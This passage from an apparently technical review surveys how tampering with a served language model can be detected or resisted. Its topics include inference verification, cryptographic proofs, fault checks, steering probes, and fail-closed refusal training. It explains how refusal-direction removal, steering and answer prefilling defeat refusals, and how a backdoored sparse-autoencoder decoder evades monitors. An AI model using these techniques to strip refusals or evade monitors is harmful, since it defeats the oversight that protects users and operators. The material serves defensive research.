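where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for the token, $g_i$ is a random number derived from the seed and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice. The correct token is the one with the highest $z_i$. If the server reported a different token, the verifier records how far its $z$ falls short, up to a fixed maximum, and averages these gaps over many tokens. A gap near zero probably comes from rounding, while a large one suggests that something else has changed. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

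This method, Token-DiFR, needs no data from the server beyond the usual output and the seed. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs far fewer tokens, but like TOPLOC, it cannot show who wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues report results as an AUC, a measure of how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They calculated it for settings with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

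| Method | Changes tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Different model, altered prompts, lower precision | All | None |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights, 8-bit stored attention values, wrong seed, wrong temperature, sampling bugs | For 4-bit weights, AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens | Up to 1% |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights, 8-bit stored attention values | For 4-bit weights, AUC above 0.999 with 2 tokens | Up to 1% |

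Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. Token-DiFR typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the server was storing attention values in an 8-bit format. With one of the three models, it missed two of the smallest changes when the tolerance was wide enough to cover two types of GPU, but detected them when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server. The verifier should therefore copy the server's set-up closely, although this brings back the risk that both will fail in the same way.

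None of these experiments tested flipped bits, steering or the removal of refusals. Token-DiFR would probably find a large gap at the start of an answer that the correct model would have refused to give. But once the answer has begun, the correct model may continue it much as the altered one did, so an average over hundreds of tokens could hide the few large gaps. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores giving more weight to rare, large gaps better detected occasional sampling bugs. The same scores might also better detect the removal of refusals, but this would need to be tested.

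Both methods require the verifier to have the weights, so an operator can check its own servers and a customer can check an open-weight model, but a customer of a closed model cannot use them. They also require a GPU, or several for a large model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes the verifier's need for a GPU. The server commits to its activations with a short cryptographic tag, and the verifier asks for proofs about selected layers. On LLaMA2 this added 0.97% to the server's time and 0.12% for the verifier. Baser and colleagues report up to 48% more robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needed a GPU. The cryptography stops the server from changing its activations after committing to them, but whether the verifier finds a wrong answer still depends on which layers it selects.

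### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that particular weights produced a particular answer, and anyone can check it without running the model. Unlike a matrix checksum, it ties the operands to a published commitment, so a server can't substitute altered weights or activations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way to detect a provider that secretly substitutes another model or an attacker who tampers with the answer.

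Proving a computation has quickly become faster, but it is still slow and expensive. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. It is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, a system from 2024. Across the models and lengths tested, however, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents per request, or about $16 per million tokens, whereas Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating a million tokens at a few dollars.

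Anthropic's FlashProve handles a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve also keeps the weights secret, which Sable does not. However, according to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, while a Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random choices and where it stops.

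Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof is exact, but it covers only that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. An operator would have to serve the whole-number model to customers and test its refusals separately, because it may not refuse everything the original does.

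At these speeds, proofs suit audits better than live conversation, where a user would wait another minute and a half for the proof of a long answer. Like a signature on the weights, a proof can't be used to detect that someone weakened the model's refusals before the operator made the commitment.

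## Detecting abnormal values and internal states

A detector can check activations using only a record of what is normal. It doesn't need the correct values in advance or a second run of the calculation to compare with the first. Chip designers use sensors that measure the physical conditions around a computation, while most detectors for neural networks examine the numbers inside it.

### Sensing the disturbance

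A hardware sensor responds to physical tampering with the chip, such as a lowered voltage or an electromagnetic pulse, whether or not the tampering corrupts a value, so the same sensor can help protect the weights, the activations and the checking code. Horvath and colleagues recommend electromagnetic sensors and shielding around the memory connections of boards like those they attacked, but they tested neither.

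Some sensors are part of the circuit itself. A Razor flip-flop is a one-bit storage cell that reads its input twice in quick succession and reports an error if the two readings differ. A difference means that the signal arrived too late, which can happen when the voltage drops. *ReaLM* (2025), a paper on fault tolerance for language models, rates these cells high on detection but low on hardware efficiency, scalability and compatibility with AI chips.

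Sensors miss tampering that leaves physical conditions normal. For example, Rowhammer uses memory accesses that the hardware permits, and steering uses ordinary arithmetic. To detect either, a defender has to check the stored or computed values.

### Invalid numbers

The simplest check is for values that are infinite or "not a number" (NaN). Computers store most of a model's numbers in a floating-point format, which has a sign, an exponent that sets the rough size, and a fraction that supplies the digits. If every bit of the exponent is 1, the value is either infinity or NaN. Almost any sum or product that includes a NaN is also a NaN, so a check at the end of a calculation can often reveal a fault that occurred earlier on.

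The robot arm in the FATCAT experiments had a check of this kind. Its memory was encrypted, so a fault replaced a whole block of eight numbers with random bits. The numbers were in FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, and a random value has all five set to 1 once in 32 times. The chance of at least one invalid value in the block is

$$1-\left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^8\approx 22\%.$$

When Horvath and colleagues simulated such faults, between 19% and 47% of them led to an invalid number in the robot's planned movements, depending on which data they damaged. The rate can exceed 22% because a fault can also produce a very large but valid number that later overflows FP16's maximum of 65,504. The check would be weaker with bfloat16, whose eight exponent bits make only one random value in 256 invalid. The chance that a block of eight contains an invalid value then falls from 22% to about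 3%, though later overflows would add to it.

In five sets of tests, the researchers then fired real pulses while the model was planning movements. They compared each plan with the one the model would have made without the fault.

| Outcome | Definition | Share of pulses, by set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The plan contained an invalid number | 16% to 49% |
| Erratic | The plan changed by at least 10°, and it broke the joint limits or jumped suddenly | 0% to 11% |
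| Silent | The plan changed by at least 10° but looked like an ordinary movement | 0% to 7% |

The other pulses changed the plan by less than 10° or not at all. Among the faults that led to one of the three outcomes in the table, the invalid-number check caught between 70% and 90%. That is a good result for such a simple test, but it missed every fault that caused a movement that could hurt someone.

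A further check on the motor commands could catch the erratic plans, which by definition broke the joint limits or moved a joint by more than 10° from one step to the next. It would miss the silent ones, because the arm might make the same movements in normal work. In the first runs that produced silent faults, the typical plan changed by 21° to 26°, and the largest change was 73°.

None of the persistent faults, which occurred while the robot loaded its model, had a silent outcome. In the erratic cases the paper details, weights smaller than 0.05 became numbers in the thousands. These are valid numbers but far outside the normal range for weights.

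Horvath and colleagues expect invalid numbers to be rarer on devices without memory encryption, because a pulse there may flip only a few bits instead of scrambling a block. If so, a check for invalid numbers would miss more faults on those devices.

### Keeping values within their normal range

A defender can limit values to a much narrower range than the number format allows. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents a method for this called Ranger. Before deployment, Ranger runs the network on training data and records the largest value at certain points in each layer. After deployment, it reduces any larger value at those points to the recorded maximum.

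Ranger works because the most harmful faults usually produce very large values. In a 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about $1.7\times10^{38}$. If the recorded maximum is 10, Ranger replaces the huge value with 10, which is still wrong but close enough for many networks to tolerate. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by less than a ten-millionth, which needs no correction. In one of the paper's examples, a fault changed a self-driving car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the network produced 156.91°.

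Chen and colleagues tested Ranger, which limits the values inside a network, on eight networks by flipping one random bit per run. Ranger reduced the share of faults that changed the result from 14.92% to 0.44% in the image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in two driving networks. It added about 0.5% to the computation and did not reduce accuracy. Normal values rarely exceeded the limits. In one classifier, this happened for 5 of 50,000 images.

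These were random faults in the arithmetic circuits, and the researchers assumed ECC protected the memory. Ranger also corrects values without raising an alarm, so an operator who relied on it alone might not know an attack was under way.

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, that the benefit depends on how researchers inject the faults. They compared Ranger with two similar methods on three image classifiers. They first changed the networks' weights directly, as many studies do. They then altered the inputs and results of individual GPU instructions, which is closer to how a defective chip behaves.

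In two of the networks, all three methods clearly reduced the share of faults that changed the prediction. In the third, ResNet18, they made almost no difference when the researchers changed the weights, and Ranger and one other method made the results worse when the researchers altered instructions. Changing the weights never crashed the program, but altering instructions crashed it in up to 47.5% of cases. Esposito and colleagues injected permanent faults, which Ranger was not designed for, so their results do not contradict the original ones, but they are a reason to test a range check with the kind of fault it will face.

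Limits on activation values may also be less effective in language models. *RangeGuard* (2026) notes that most studies of faults across a whole network use image classifiers, and cites evidence that errors spread differently in transformers, the type of network behind language models. Language models also have a few activations that are normally very large, such as one in OPT-125M that was about 30 times the size of its neighbours. A single limit for the whole layer would have to allow that value, so a fault could make a neighbouring value about 30 times larger without exceeding the limit.

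### Why steering can look ordinary

Steering can avoid range checks altogether. Write $h$ for a list of activations and $\hat r$ for the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Removing the refusal direction gives

$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r,\qquad |h'|^2=|h|^2-(\hat r\cdot h)^2.$$

The new list is never longer than the old one, so a check for unusually large activations has little to find.

Adding a vector can be just as hard to notice. Suppose an attacker adds a vector of length 8, spread evenly across 4,096 activations. Each activation changes by only $8/\sqrt{4096}=0.125$, which could easily fall within normal variation. But if the defender knows the vector's direction and measures how far the activations extend along it, that measurement changes by the full 8. A program that takes such a measurement is called a probe.

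How well a probe works depends on how much the measurement varies between normal prompts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give a formula for the best possible detector when this variation follows a normal distribution:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

Here $v$ is the added vector, $\alpha$ is its strength and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary from prompt to prompt. Steering is easiest to detect when it is strong and moves the activations in a direction where they normally vary little.

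The ratio also limits how far a defender can reduce false alarms without missing many steered prompts. Suppose steering shifts the measurement by 3.3 standard deviations. A threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of normal prompts catches about 95% of the steered ones. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms to 0.1% of normal prompts reduces detection to about 58%. Catching 95% at this higher threshold would require a shift of about 4.7 standard deviations.

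### Probes for known directions

*SteeringFrames* (2026) tested probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts both images and text. Specially trained frames steered the model by shifting its activations towards chosen traits. The attacker here changes only the input, but a probe can look for the resulting shift just as it would for direct tampering.

The researchers set the probes to allow a 5% false alarm rate. A probe on the direction that a frame was trained to produce detected the frame on 91% to 100% of 96 test prompts. Probes on random directions had median detection rates of 6% to 49%, depending on the frame. A random-noise frame of the same size set off the alarm on at most 7% of prompts, so the probes were responding to the steering and not just to any change in the image.

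The defender therefore has to know roughly which direction to watch. The refusal direction is an obvious choice, because harmful requests normally shift the activations along it. In this model, a probe on the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When a frame steered the model towards compliance, the AUC fell to 0.55, little better than chance. The steering had changed the quantity that the probe measured, so harmful requests gave readings similar to those of harmless ones.

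An operator who uses the refusal direction to recognise dangerous requests could therefore lose the model's refusals and the monitor at the same time. Both would fail from a single cause, as two copies of a model do when they load the same altered file. A separate classifier that reads only the text of the request would not share this weakness.

### Training a model to report steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to train models to detect steering themselves. They fine-tuned seven models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, to detect whether someone had added a concept to their activations and to identify it. The training used 500 concepts, and half of the examples contained an added concept. The other half had random noise, no change, or a concept that did not match the prompt.

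The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Before training, no model had reported more than 8.1% of the additions. Afterwards, detection ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and five of the seven models detected more than 85%. Qwen 2.5 32B also named the right concept 71.2% of the time. No model gave a false alarm on the test's clean prompts.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but it does not show that the rate would be low enough for a busy service. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials without a false alarm. In a separate test that varied where in the prompt the addition occurred, one model, Gemma 2 9B, gave false alarms in 4% to 6% of clean trials.

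Detection also depended on how the vector was made. The training vectors were differences in means, as is the usual estimate of the refusal direction. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B on vectors of the same length made by other methods. They also measured the cosine similarity of these vectors to the training vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors.

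| Vectors | Cosine similarity to the training vectors | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Other averages, and directions taken from classifiers | 0.70 to 0.94 | 64% to 96% |
| Directions from three statistical methods | 0.24 to 0.29 | 1% to 9% |
| Random direction | About 0 | 0% |

The model had therefore learned to recognise a family of directions rather than tampering in general. An attacker could steer with a vector outside that family. The training also taught the models to ignore random noise, so they would probably fail to report many accidental faults.

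Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. The researchers tried to make five models give particular wrong answers to factual questions. All five trained versions gave these answers more often than the originals, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B, which had the second-highest detection rate after Qwen 2.5 32B, had the largest increase, from 14.1% to 39.6%.

Part of this increase arose because strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, which did not count as a successful attack. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, but often gave the wrong answer that the steering was meant to produce.

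The results on harmful requests are harder to excuse. Even without steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original. When the researchers steered both versions towards compliance, the trained version's compliance rate was 32 to 36 percentage points higher at every steering strength. Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out that even light fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident, so a different training recipe might avoid some of this damage.

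The training could also make models worse at other tasks. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying only 90% of the change to its weights kept the detection rate but raised the score to only 33.2%. The Qwen models' abilities declined less.

Even if a model had none of these side effects, an attacker might be able to suppress its report of tampering, because the report comes from the same computation that the attacker is altering. The researchers also asked the models directly about tampering, which an ordinary user would not do. An operator would have to ask separately, and an add-on that acts only on certain requests could stay inactive while the model answered that question.

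### Models that recover on their own

Some models occasionally recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability but began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly correct explanation.

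Another language model judged whether each answer restarted openly and whether the last attempt was better than the first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering restarted, so an open restart was a reliable sign of steering on these questions, but most steered answers did not contain one. The method could not count answers that returned to the subject without saying so.

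Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

Another experiment suggests that off-topic text in the large model's answer is enough to trigger most restarts, without the model detecting the change in its activations. The researchers gave off-topic text from steered answers to the same model without steering and let it continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. It also improved the answer in about 95% of its restarts, compared with about half for the steered model.

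The wording of the model's correction seemed to help it stay on topic afterwards. Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after a normal on-topic passage of the same length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the words alone caused the extra improvement or some internal mechanism also contributed.

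These findings give little reason to expect protection against steering that removes refusals. In the experiments, steering pulled the answer away from the question, and the model could detect the error in its own text. A model steered to comply with a harmful request would still be answering the question, so its text might contain no such error. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards harmful content. They also warn that stronger resistance could interfere with steering that an operator uses for safety, because the model cannot distinguish it from tampering.

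### Removing the steering at run time

A defence can also try to cancel the steering instead of raising an alarm. In October 2026, Yan and colleagues tested one such defence, which they call scrubbing, against the malicious add-on they had built to promote certain brands. Scrubbing suppresses anomalous-looking changes to the activations. It also orthogonalises the path of the activations from layer to layer, which usually means subtracting the part that points in an unwanted direction. It doesn't require retraining or a list of known malicious vectors.

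The 80% reduction in the add-on's success rate applies only "under the evaluated configuration". If the reduction is from the highest rate, 97.8%, the add-on would still have succeeded in about one case in five. The attack would be much less useful, but someone who could repeat a request would soon get the result they wanted.

The paper does not report scrubbing's false-alarm rate, its computational overhead, or its effect on ordinary answers. It also does not show whether scrubbing preserves helpful steering. The same add-on also strengthened refusals, and a defence that removed all steering would remove that benefit. The test covered manipulated shopping advice, so it provides no direct evidence about attacks on refusal.

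### When tampering is rare

A detector that looks excellent in the laboratory can still be almost useless in service, because tampering is much rarer there than in a test. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and an attacker tampers with ten of them. The detector catches 95% of tampered requests and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of normal ones. On an average day it raises

$$10\times0.95=9.5$$

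real alarms and

$$999{,}990\times0.001\approx1{,}000$$

false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5+1{,}000}\approx0.94\%.$$

More than 99% of the alarms are therefore false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one normal request in a thousand. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than detecting more tampered requests, since catching all ten would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 1%.

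| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50,000 | 9.5 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

The first row uses the false-alarm rate from the test in *SteeringFrames*. That rate is reasonable for comparing probes, but an operator could not investigate 50,000 alarms a day. Raising the threshold to reach a lower row also makes the detector miss more attacks, unless the steering is strong, as the example with standard deviations showed.

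A second check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it also catches 95% of tampered requests and gives false alarms on 1% of normal ones. It would reduce the thousand false alarms to about ten and keep nine of the real ones, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two probes on the same activations might both react to an unusual but harmless prompt, and then the second would remove few false alarms. Rerunning the request on a trusted machine is a slower but more independent check.

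False alarms are also much less of a problem when tampering lasts. If a steering add-on or a damaged weight affects every request on a server that handles 10,000 a day, daily alarms rise from about 10 to about 9,500. Operators can see from this jump that something has changed without deciding whether any particular alarm is real. A detector that raises too many false alarms to judge single requests may therefore still be good at finding persistent faults and permanent steering.

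### Attacks on the monitor

The calculation above assumes that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. In published tests, adaptive attackers, who know about a monitor and adjust their attack to it, have evaded monitors that read activations.

An attacker may also tamper with parts of the monitor. Many tools for reading activations use a sparse autoencoder, a small network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations into a list of features that people can often interpret, most of them zero. The decoder turns the features back into activations. Some operators place the autoencoder in the middle of the model, so the later layers receive the decoder's output instead of the original activations. These operators can then change the model's behaviour by editing a feature.

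Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, modified only the decoder, training it to make three language models add a line to the programs they wrote. The line printed a harmless greeting, but the same method could insert harmful code. In another version, the line was meant to appear only when the prompt contained a particular cue. The language models' weights never changed, and the encoder still produced the same features for any given activations, so neither checking the models' weights nor inspecting those features would have revealed the tampering.

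Comparing the autoencoder with a trusted digest would not detect this attack, because the attacker publishes the altered file and the digest would match it. Ahlers and colleagues conclude that operators should treat such tools as part of the system they have to secure. A monitor that only reads the activations and passes nothing back to the model avoids this attack. Someone who altered the monitor could still make it miss things, but could not use it to change the model's answers.

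AI developers are also working on tools that read activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into readable text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, calls it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The main concern there is bad behaviour that comes from the model itself, not tampering by an outsider. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as still poorly understood.

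## Training refusal that survives the loss of a part

Integrity checks, repeated computation and monitors are all ways to detect tampering. A developer can also prepare for undetected tampering by training the model to keep refusing after it loses some of the features its refusals normally rely on. This protection is part of the weights, so it needs no root of trust. A developer can't add a second refusal mechanism by hand, the way a chip designer adds a second circuit, so they have to design the training to produce one.

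### Several features, one point of failure

Ordinary training does not produce this kind of backup. Coalson and Hong found that refusal fails open when the main direction is gone, even though several features contribute to refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated the basic experiment on four models. Removing one direction cut the refusal rate from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

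Some jailbreaks also work by suppressing the refusal direction. Coalson and Hong studied a version of Gemma2-9B that still answered 82% of harmful requests when a jailbreak disguised their wording. The jailbreak reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity while the model answered cut the attack success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The loss of this one direction therefore explains nearly all of the jailbreak's success on that model.

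Refusal may be easy to remove because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked these repetitive openings to refusal features that lie in only a few dimensions. More varied openings could spread the features out and make refusal harder to remove. This was a case study of one model with about a billion weights, so it doesn't show how common this cause is.

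### Training with the known directions removed

Coalson and Hong's defence works in rounds. In each round, the researchers use an optimisation method from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) to find a direction on which the current model's refusal depends, and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while they remove every direction on the list from its activations. The model can't use these directions, so it has to develop another way to refuse, which the researchers look for in the next round.

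Removing several directions extends the formula for removing one. Let $q_1,\dots,q_k$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together cover all the directions on the list. Then the activations $h$ become

$$h'=h-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(q_i\cdot h)\,q_i.$$

The training objective has two parts. The first preserves refusal. For a harmful prompt $x$ and a refusal $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1,y_2,\dots$, it is

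$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}=-\sum_t\log f_\theta\big(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t};\ \text{listed directions removed}\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each next token of the refusal. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the sum, so it makes the refusal likely even though the listed directions are gone.

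The second part preserves ordinary behaviour. For a harmless prompt and its normal answer, it compares the new model with the original, $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. The researchers leave all directions in place for this part, without which a model could score well by refusing everything.

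Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the second term. Gemma2-2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests when $\lambda$ was 0 and 94.5% when it was 2, while the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong set $\lambda$ to 1 and ran ten rounds, with 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones. In most cases the model trained on refusals and answers it had written itself, so the training did not also push it towards another model's style.

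### Results when directions are removed

Coalson and Hong tested four models by removing a refusal direction from the activations. They computed the direction by difference in means and by optimisation, and the table gives the average attack success rate over the two tests. Continuous adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to the numbers that represent its input text. Latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal are described below.

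| Model | Undefended | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Continuous adversarial training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 65.0% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 92.5% | 37.5% | 26.8% | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 92.0% | 46.8% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 52.0% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 75.4% | 22.4% | 11.8% | 5.5% | 2.5% |

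Fail-closed training clearly has the best average, although continuous adversarial training did slightly better on Llama3-8B. Fail-closed training was also weakest on that model, which resisted every attempt when the researchers removed the difference-in-means direction but answered 17% of the harmful requests when they removed the optimised direction.

In another test on Llama3-8B, the researchers removed all ten directions found during training, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to only 1%. It reached 97% for a variant whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still rely on the earlier ones. Removing the directions together during training is therefore essential to the method.

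The 1% is less impressive than it looks, because the last round of training had already prepared the model for the loss of these same ten directions, and only the prompts in the test were new. Removing one newly computed direction did far more harm (17%) than removing all ten.

The model also has fewer than ten working parts. Only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful prompts, and the other five were barely active. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in some way that a single direction can't capture. When they added the directions one at a time to the activations for harmless prompts, three of the ten cut compliance to below 10%, so each of those three can cause refusal alone.

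A separate test switched off groups of neurons that seemed to matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. Three of four undefended models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy. After fail-closed training, the models lost about 19% of their accuracy before reaching that rate. An attacker could still remove refusal this way, but the resulting model would be noticeably less accurate.

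All of these tests altered the activations precisely, in software, so they do not show how the trained models would respond to the scattered damage that electromagnetic pulses caused in the FATCAT experiments.

### Over-refusal and ability

Training of this kind can make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Coalson and Hong measured it on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions that use violent words innocently. Across five models, average compliance over the two sets was 88.5% with this training, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% with the other defences.

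That average obscures most of the damage because it includes ordinary instructions, where compliance barely changed. On harmless prompts that look harmful, average compliance fell from 92.4% before training to 79.6% after. Llama2-7B fell from 72% to 46%, while Qwen2.5-14B improved slightly. There were only 50 of these prompts, so each counts for two percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

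Abilities declined only slightly. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 63.4% to 62.9%, and the average conversation score fell from 6.6 to 6.3 out of 10.

### When someone else starts the answer

A person who controls the serving software can write the first words of a model's answer and let the model continue. If those words agree to help, many models go on to help. Fail-closed training reduced the average success rate of this attack across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, three models complied in at most 5.5% of cases, but Llama3-8B complied in 83.5% to 87.5%, depending on how many words the researchers supplied.

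DeepRefusal, a defence that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, includes training examples that fail-closed training probably needed. In these, a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse from that point. In the researchers' own tests, attacks that supplied such an opening succeeded against a Llama3-8B with DeepRefusal 0.4% of the time. When they left those examples out of the training, the rate was 83.7%, nearly the same as for fail-closed training. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may need specific training against supplied openings.

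The two results also limit what it means for a refusal to be redundant, because a backup trained for the loss of a direction may do nothing when an attacker supplies the opening of the response, and vice versa.

### Latent adversarial training, DeepRefusal and circuit breakers

Earlier training methods had tried to protect refusal from changes inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) searches for small changes to the activations that draw out harmful answers, then trains the model to behave well despite them. The method limits the size of these changes, but an attacker who removes a refusal direction doesn't have to stay within any limit. Each training step also takes about 11 passes through the model, compared with about two for fail-closed training.

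DeepRefusal removes one refusal direction during training, at randomly chosen layers and tokens. The direction stays the same throughout, so the training never identifies what the model uses to refuse instead.

Circuit breakers instead train the model to avoid the internal states that precede harmful text, which often makes it produce nonsense. The model then fails closed, since the user gets nothing harmful, but an operator might struggle to tell the nonsense from the effect of an accidental fault.

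Three research groups have removed a difference-in-means direction from versions of Llama3-8B with these defences. The third group, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), did so in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. Their figures, given here as attack success rates, are averages over four versions of the test.

| Defence on Llama3-8B | Xie and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|
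| None | 92.5% | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 6.8% | 51.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.2% | 1.1% | Not tested |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | Not tested | 16.0% |
| Fail-closed training | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% |

Results for latent adversarial training range from almost no protection to very good protection. The groups that tested it used different prompts and judges, and perhaps different trained versions of the model. The version that Muhamed and colleagues tested also complied with only 20.8% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, so much of its apparent protection may have come from refusing indiscriminately.

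Results for one defence also vary between models, and studies don't always find the same pattern. DeepRefusal's developers found it weak on Llama2-7B, at 36.9%, where Coalson and Hong measured 1.0%. Circuit breakers, which did well on Llama3-8B, allowed 66.0% on Llama2-7B in tests by Xie and colleagues and 77.6% on Qwen3-8B in tests by Muhamed and colleagues. An operator therefore can't assume that a published figure applies to another model, or even to another copy of the same defence.

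Side effects are just as hard to compare. Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers cut Llama3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 75 to 43. But they list identical mathematics and general knowledge scores for Llama3-8B and Mistral with circuit breakers, which suggests a copying error. Muhamed and colleagues found almost no loss on the general knowledge test.

### Are the learned features independent?

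To an engineer, two parts are independent if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail.

Coalson and Hong show something weaker. Their method requires each new direction to differ geometrically from the earlier ones, but the threshold is so low that two directions a thousandth of a degree apart would pass. Their causal evidence is stronger, since several directions can each trigger refusal alone, and refusal survives when the others are removed. This is good evidence that redundancy protects refusal against an attacker who removes particular directions.

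It does not show that the directions fail separately. When the researchers measured the five active directions during jailbreaks, activity fell in all five together. One jailbreak reduced it by 10% to 15%. Two others reduced it by 53% to 58% in the first two directions and by 25% to 45% in the other three. Enough activity usually remained for the model to refuse, but each jailbreak weakened all five directions at once.

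The refusal features may also depend on a shared earlier step, because the model has to detect that a request is harmful before any of them can act. In one of Coalson and Hong's examples, a jailbreak hid the purpose of a request inside a fictional scenario, and the model answered, apparently without detecting the harm. If so, more refusal features would not have helped.

Latent adversarial training is a defence that can make this problem worse. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that it made Llama 2 7B's representation of refusal more concentrated. The trained model was better at resisting attacks that used directions computed on other models, but more vulnerable to attacks that used a direction computed on itself. Testing only with directions from other models would have shown an improvement.

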